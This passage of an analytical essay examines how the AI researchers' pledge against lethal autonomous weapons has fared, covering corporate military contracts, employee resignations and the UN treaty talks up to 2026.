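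The pledge describes the weapons only as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". FLI's press release adds that the targets are people. It exempts human-controlled drones, and also systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human. This corrects the researchers' mistake in 2015 of relying on the word "offensive". But FLI included the exemptions only in its explanations, not in the text that people signed.

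Suppose a company builds a quadcopter that searches a street for men of fighting age and shoots them. A signatory who writes the recognition software or sells the quadcopter breaks the pledge. This is true even if an officer launches the quadcopter, because the officer does not choose the victims.

The pledge allows a signatory to build software that searches surveillance footage for suspected fighters, provided an officer decides on each one. This holds even if the software is poor and the officer kills a family, because a person made the decision, even though the killing may be a crime. But if the officer approves forty names in ten minutes, someone who takes the argument about culpability seriously ought to conclude that the machine is deciding. The pledge omits "meaningful human control", which the KAIST letter had included three months earlier, so it has no standard for how genuine the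 officer's decision must be.

The pledge is even harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, which few signatories can have had in mind in 2018. An army might buy a model to summarise reports and later adapt it to choose targets. If "support" is read narrowly, the seller breaks the pledge only by knowingly helping with such a weapon. If it is read broadly, the seller breaks the pledge by signing a contract that leaves the army free to build one. The narrow reading is closer to ordinary usage, since a firm that sells lorries to an army does not thereby support everything the army does with them. However, it also gives sellers a reason not to ask how their models will be used. The broad reading is more persuasive when the seller knows that the buyer wants this freedom and gives up its own right to object.

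### Google's weapons principle and the drone contest

In 2018 Google also adopted its own rule against designing or deploying AI for weapons meant to hurt people, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". The rule went further than the pledge because it also covered weapons that a human decides to fire. Google deleted the rule on 4 February 2025, as TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reported.

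Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, explained the change in a blog post with Google executive James Manyika. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law.

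Deleting the rule did not break the pledge, because Google had not signed it and changing a policy is not the same as building a weapon. The promises that Hassabis and DeepMind made in 2018 still stood. But employees who objected to weapons work could no longer cite a company rule, only the promises of individual colleagues and of one division.

A year later the Pentagon ran a $100 million contest for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for a swarm of drones. The contest was to last six months and have five phases, with the later ones covering target acquisition and eventually engagement, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Musk's rocket company SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered. Neither company commented at first, and Reuters could not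 confirm the report, according to Domain-b's *SpaceX reportedly joins Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarming technology*.

Musk had signed the 2015 and 2017 letters as well as the pledge, so these reports raise a more serious suspicion than any others about a prominent signatory, but they do not prove a breach. Without the companies' proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX and xAI offered to build a system in which an operator names each target aloud, or one in which the operator tells a swarm to clear a valley and the drones decide whom to attack. If it was the second, Musk would have broken his promise on any reading, because the pledge covers development as well as use.

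Google had entered the same contest, and its proposal was among those the Pentagon selected. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company withdrew on 11 February 2026 after an internal ethics review. Google therefore still had some working internal check a year after it deleted its weapons rule.

### Anthropic and the letters of 2026

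Anthropic, the company that fought the Pentagon hardest over autonomous weapons, is not on the pledge's list of signatories. It makes the AI model Claude, and had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to reconstruct what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

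Anthropic's reasons differ from those in the pledge. In a statement quoted by Built In, the company wrote that current models were not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops and civilians. Better models could remove this objection, whereas the 2018 signatories had written "never". Anthropic had also submitted a proposal to the drone-swarm contest during the negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Its position was therefore narrower than that of the signatories, but it risked far more for it than most of them have.

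In late August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. She called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on a separate order under a procurement security law, letting the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

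While Anthropic was still negotiating, employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI wrote a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and by 10 March the letter had nearly 900. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, with the same two demands. Dean had already publicly backed both limits, and he later joined employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

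OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's limits. According to a source quoted in Axios's *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI wanted to enforce them partly by keeping its models in the cloud and off devices such as autonomous weapons. A drone then couldn't carry the model into an area where jamming cuts its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for connected drones.

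OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, objecting among other things to "lethal autonomy without human authorization" (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by May, and Anthropic was the only AI laboratory to refuse.

### Google DeepMind's Pentagon contract

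On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a classified contract with the Pentagon (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They wanted more than the signatories of the February letter had, since refusing all classified work would also rule out uses the pledge allows. Google signed the contract that same week.

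The Pentagon may now use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), the contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without human oversight", but Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. The restriction is weak because "oversight" could mean a person who approves every strike or one who watches a screen while the machine chooses targets. The Pentagon's directive also allowed autonomous weapons once senior officials had reviewed them, so a lawful purpose could include them.

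DeepMind, which builds Gemini, signed the pledge. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Gemini into a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself, so nobody has shown that DeepMind breached the pledge under a narrow reading. Under a broader reading it may have, because it supplies a model for uses that Google has agreed not to veto.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, quit over the contract and published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July 2026. He had written 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, did not act on the proposal before Google signed. Turner had also taken Dean to lunch, hoping he would threaten to resign, but Dean did not. Turner wrote in Transformer that he thought the pledge required Dean to make that threat. In his newsletter, Turner told the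 signatories still at Google that their honest options were to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

Turner interprets the pledge broadly. The signatories promised not to support autonomous weapons, but they did not promise to leave any employer who might one day sell to someone building them. A senior person who resigns also loses the influence that Turner wanted Dean to use. Turner's demand for an explanation is harder to fault, because Hassabis made his promise in public and could say in public how he thinks the contract fits it. Dean left Google later that summer. In a note added to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) in August, Turner welcomed this as a way of honouring the pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon.

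More departures followed, including that of the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Her objection is broader than the pledge's because it applies whether or not a human makes the decision to kill.

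Other DeepMind employees in Britain have stayed and have been trying to form a union since the April contract. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to let them hold a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith. The organisers told Steinhorn, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), that they want a collective agreement allowing staff to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that lets armies automate killing. An engineer who keeps the 2018 pledge today risks losing their job, but such an agreement would require DeepMind to accept the refusal.

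## How governments responded, 2017 to 2026

### Canada and Australia

The GGE met a week after the Canadian and Australian researchers had written to their prime ministers, and neither government announced support for a ban at the meeting. The researchers got most of what they wanted from Canada, on paper, in December 2019, when Justin Trudeau published instructions for his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems".

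The instructions had little visible effect at the UN. By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 30 states that wanted a ban, and Canada was not among them. In 2023 Canada, Australia, the United States, Britain, Japan and others submitted draft articles to the GGE that would prohibit autonomous weapons no army could use lawfully, which the laws of war already forbid. In November 2025, 44 states told the CCW that they were ready to negotiate. The United Nations (2025) list of these states includes France, Germany, Italy and 14 other NATO members, but neither Canada nor Australia. In 2017 the Canadian government could have argued that no NATO member backed a ban, but by November 2025 it had not joined these allies in the smaller step of agreeing to negotiate.

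Australia declined more openly, calling a ban premature. In August 2018 it sided with Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States against opening treaty negotiations. It gave its fullest reasons in a March 2019 paper to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on its "system of control". Australian officials argued that people control a weapon throughout its life, because lawyers review it, engineers test it and commanders set the rules for its use. On this view, a person need not also control the moment of attack.

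People exercise much of their control over any weapon before anyone fires it, and good testing would go some way towards meeting Walsh's worry about machines that make mistakes. But the lawyers, engineers and commanders could all do their work properly without any of them deciding whom the weapon attacks, and Kerr and his co-authors had objected to the absence of that human decision.

### The UN talks from 2017 to 2025

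The GGE's first session in November 2017 lasted five days, and the delegates agreed on little beyond meeting again for ten days in 2018. By the end of the April 2018 session, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had joined the states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26.

China's support for a ban was more limited than it looked, because its diplomats wanted to prohibit using the weapons but not developing or producing them. They also defined the weapons very narrowly in a working paper, counting only those that nobody could stop once started and that could teach themselves to do things their makers had not expected. This definition would exempt a drone with an off switch, and few armies would want the weapons it covered.

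In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This addressed a fear of the 2018 pledge's signatories, that nobody would be culpable for a machine's killings, but it left open who would be responsible, and none of the principles is binding. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, states again failed to agree on negotiations, but they gave the GGE ten more days in March and July 2022 (United Nations, 2022).

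In 2023 the treaty's supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a great power, although the resolution binds nobody. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
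| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but states have voted for stronger action each time. In 2023 they only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which the United Nations published in 2024. In October 2026 they called on the CCW's members to proceed to negotiations. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025 and 2026. Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted no in 2026, and China abstained.

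The GGE also received a new mandate in 2023, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the group could draft the contents of an agreement but not decide whether it would be a treaty. Its Dutch chair presented a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research, which monitors the subject for the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots, counted more than 70 states that held this view.

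The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 showed that a growing majority has little influence there. Its Ugandan president had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which a women's peace organisation publishes. They set the dates for the GGE's last two sessions and for the Seventh Review Conference.

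The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the next day that 128 countries had agreed on the text. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the text in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. A weapon does not count if the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. Under the text, states should limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine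 too readily.

After thirteen years of debate, agreeing on a description of these weapons was progress, and the boundary it sets is close to the one the researchers had wanted. But the group could not agree on what to forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support, but the final text omitted it.

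### The Seventh Review Conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026, but they had not even begun to negotiate one when the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Three proposals were on the table. 日本時事新聞 compared them with the decision that came out at the end:

| Proposal | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
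|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

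The United States had explained its position in a working paper on 4 November. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown that the weapons needed new legal limits. Flexibility is an advantage in a field that changes this fast. The argument about speed is weaker, because the United States wanted until the end of 2029 for a first version, a year longer than the states that proposed a protocol by 2028, and because governments can drop a voluntary guideline as quickly as they adopt it.

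Russia objected to the agenda on the opening day. The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and some formal meetings were cancelled. The talks continued behind closed doors. Support for a treaty was still broad. Halfway through the week, the campaigners published their own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, gives around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. This figure is not comparable with the 30 states that had called for a ban by 2020, because a binding instrument could permit many autonomous weapons and only regulate their use.

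Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracked the wording almost hour by hour. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the news agencies confirm the outline. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal for a protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone understood. The treaty's supporters then retreated from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

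At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen still directed the GGE to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected both phrases. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, supporters had given up the reference to prohibitions, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". The meeting ended after four.

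Under the final mandate, the GGE will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should put them into practice. In 2028 it will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. It meets next on 1 March 2027. The states approved one more full-time employee for the treaty's small secretariat and estimated the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700. Money is no longer the obstacle it was in 2017, when Walsh complained that the talks had stalled over a sum of about that size.

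Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the result of the UN talks an "empty agreement". He said states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at FLI, expected the weapons to spread in the meantime, since some are already easy to buy or even build. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, considered the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament.

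Tegmark's verdict is a little harsh, because the previous mandate was to collect elements for a text and the new one is to write it, with a binding protocol among the possible results. But any state can block that result in 2028, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in 2026. There is little reason to expect a protocol unless Russia or the United States changes its position.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that states can propose a protocol in writing under Article 8 of the convention, and the Secretary-General must then consult all the members. A majority can have a conference called, but if the conference worked by consensus, it would face the same vetoes. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and again for cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the states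 that joined, so 日本時事新聞 objects that Japan would accept limits while North Korea, Russia and China did not. Whether a treaty without the main arms producers is worth having depends on how far stigma would restrain them, as Walsh thought it had with blinding lasers and landmines.

### What the letters contributed

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that CCW states held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before they created the GGE. The first two meetings took place before the researchers released their letter in July 2015, so the letter cannot have started the diplomacy. Walsh has said that it helped to start the formal talks, which can only refer to the step from informal to formal talks in December 2016.

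There is some evidence for that step. Writing two months before the decision, Sauer (2016) said in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the weapons had drawn widespread media attention, particularly since the letter, and that the subject had climbed the CCW's agenda with unprecedented speed. But Sauer also described a coalition of more than 61 groups in 26 countries pressing for a ban at the same time, and 14 states had already called for one. The letter probably made the decision easier, but nobody can say that the states would have decided otherwise without it.

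Scholars of disarmament have found that experts matter most when they have allies or posts inside institutions. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others, and found that a few large organisations act as gatekeepers. A small committee of roboticists and philosophers had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2009, but the issue became prominent only when Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012. Emanuel Adler's 1992 study of nuclear arms control describes how American scientists and strategists developed the idea of limiting missile defences, carried it into government and discussed it with their Soviet counterparts for years before the 1972 treaty. An open letter involves much less than that, though Russell's briefings to diplomats and officials come closer.

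The letters may have helped most in answering the objection, raised by some states at the CCW, that a ban would hold back AI research in general. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, replied in November 2017 that the Canadian and Australian letters showed this worry was misplaced, because the researchers themselves were asking for the ban. Nobody else could have answered the objection with the same authority. By 2026 the United States was instead basing its case on flexibility and the protection of civilians.

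The national letters offer a rough test, because each asked one government for something definite. Canada wrote the goal into a minister's instructions but then did little about it, and Australia declined. Belgium, whose scientists had written to their government in December 2017, went furthest. Its parliament voted for a ban in July 2018, and the country later co-sponsored the General Assembly's draft resolution on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2025). In 2026 it was one of the seven states that wanted a protocol within a year. The scientists may have contributed to this, but Belgium had also been among the first countries to outlaw landmines and cluster munitions, so its politicians perhaps needed little persuading. The United States and Russia, whose delegations weakened the mandate in 2026, received no such letter from their own researchers in 2017.
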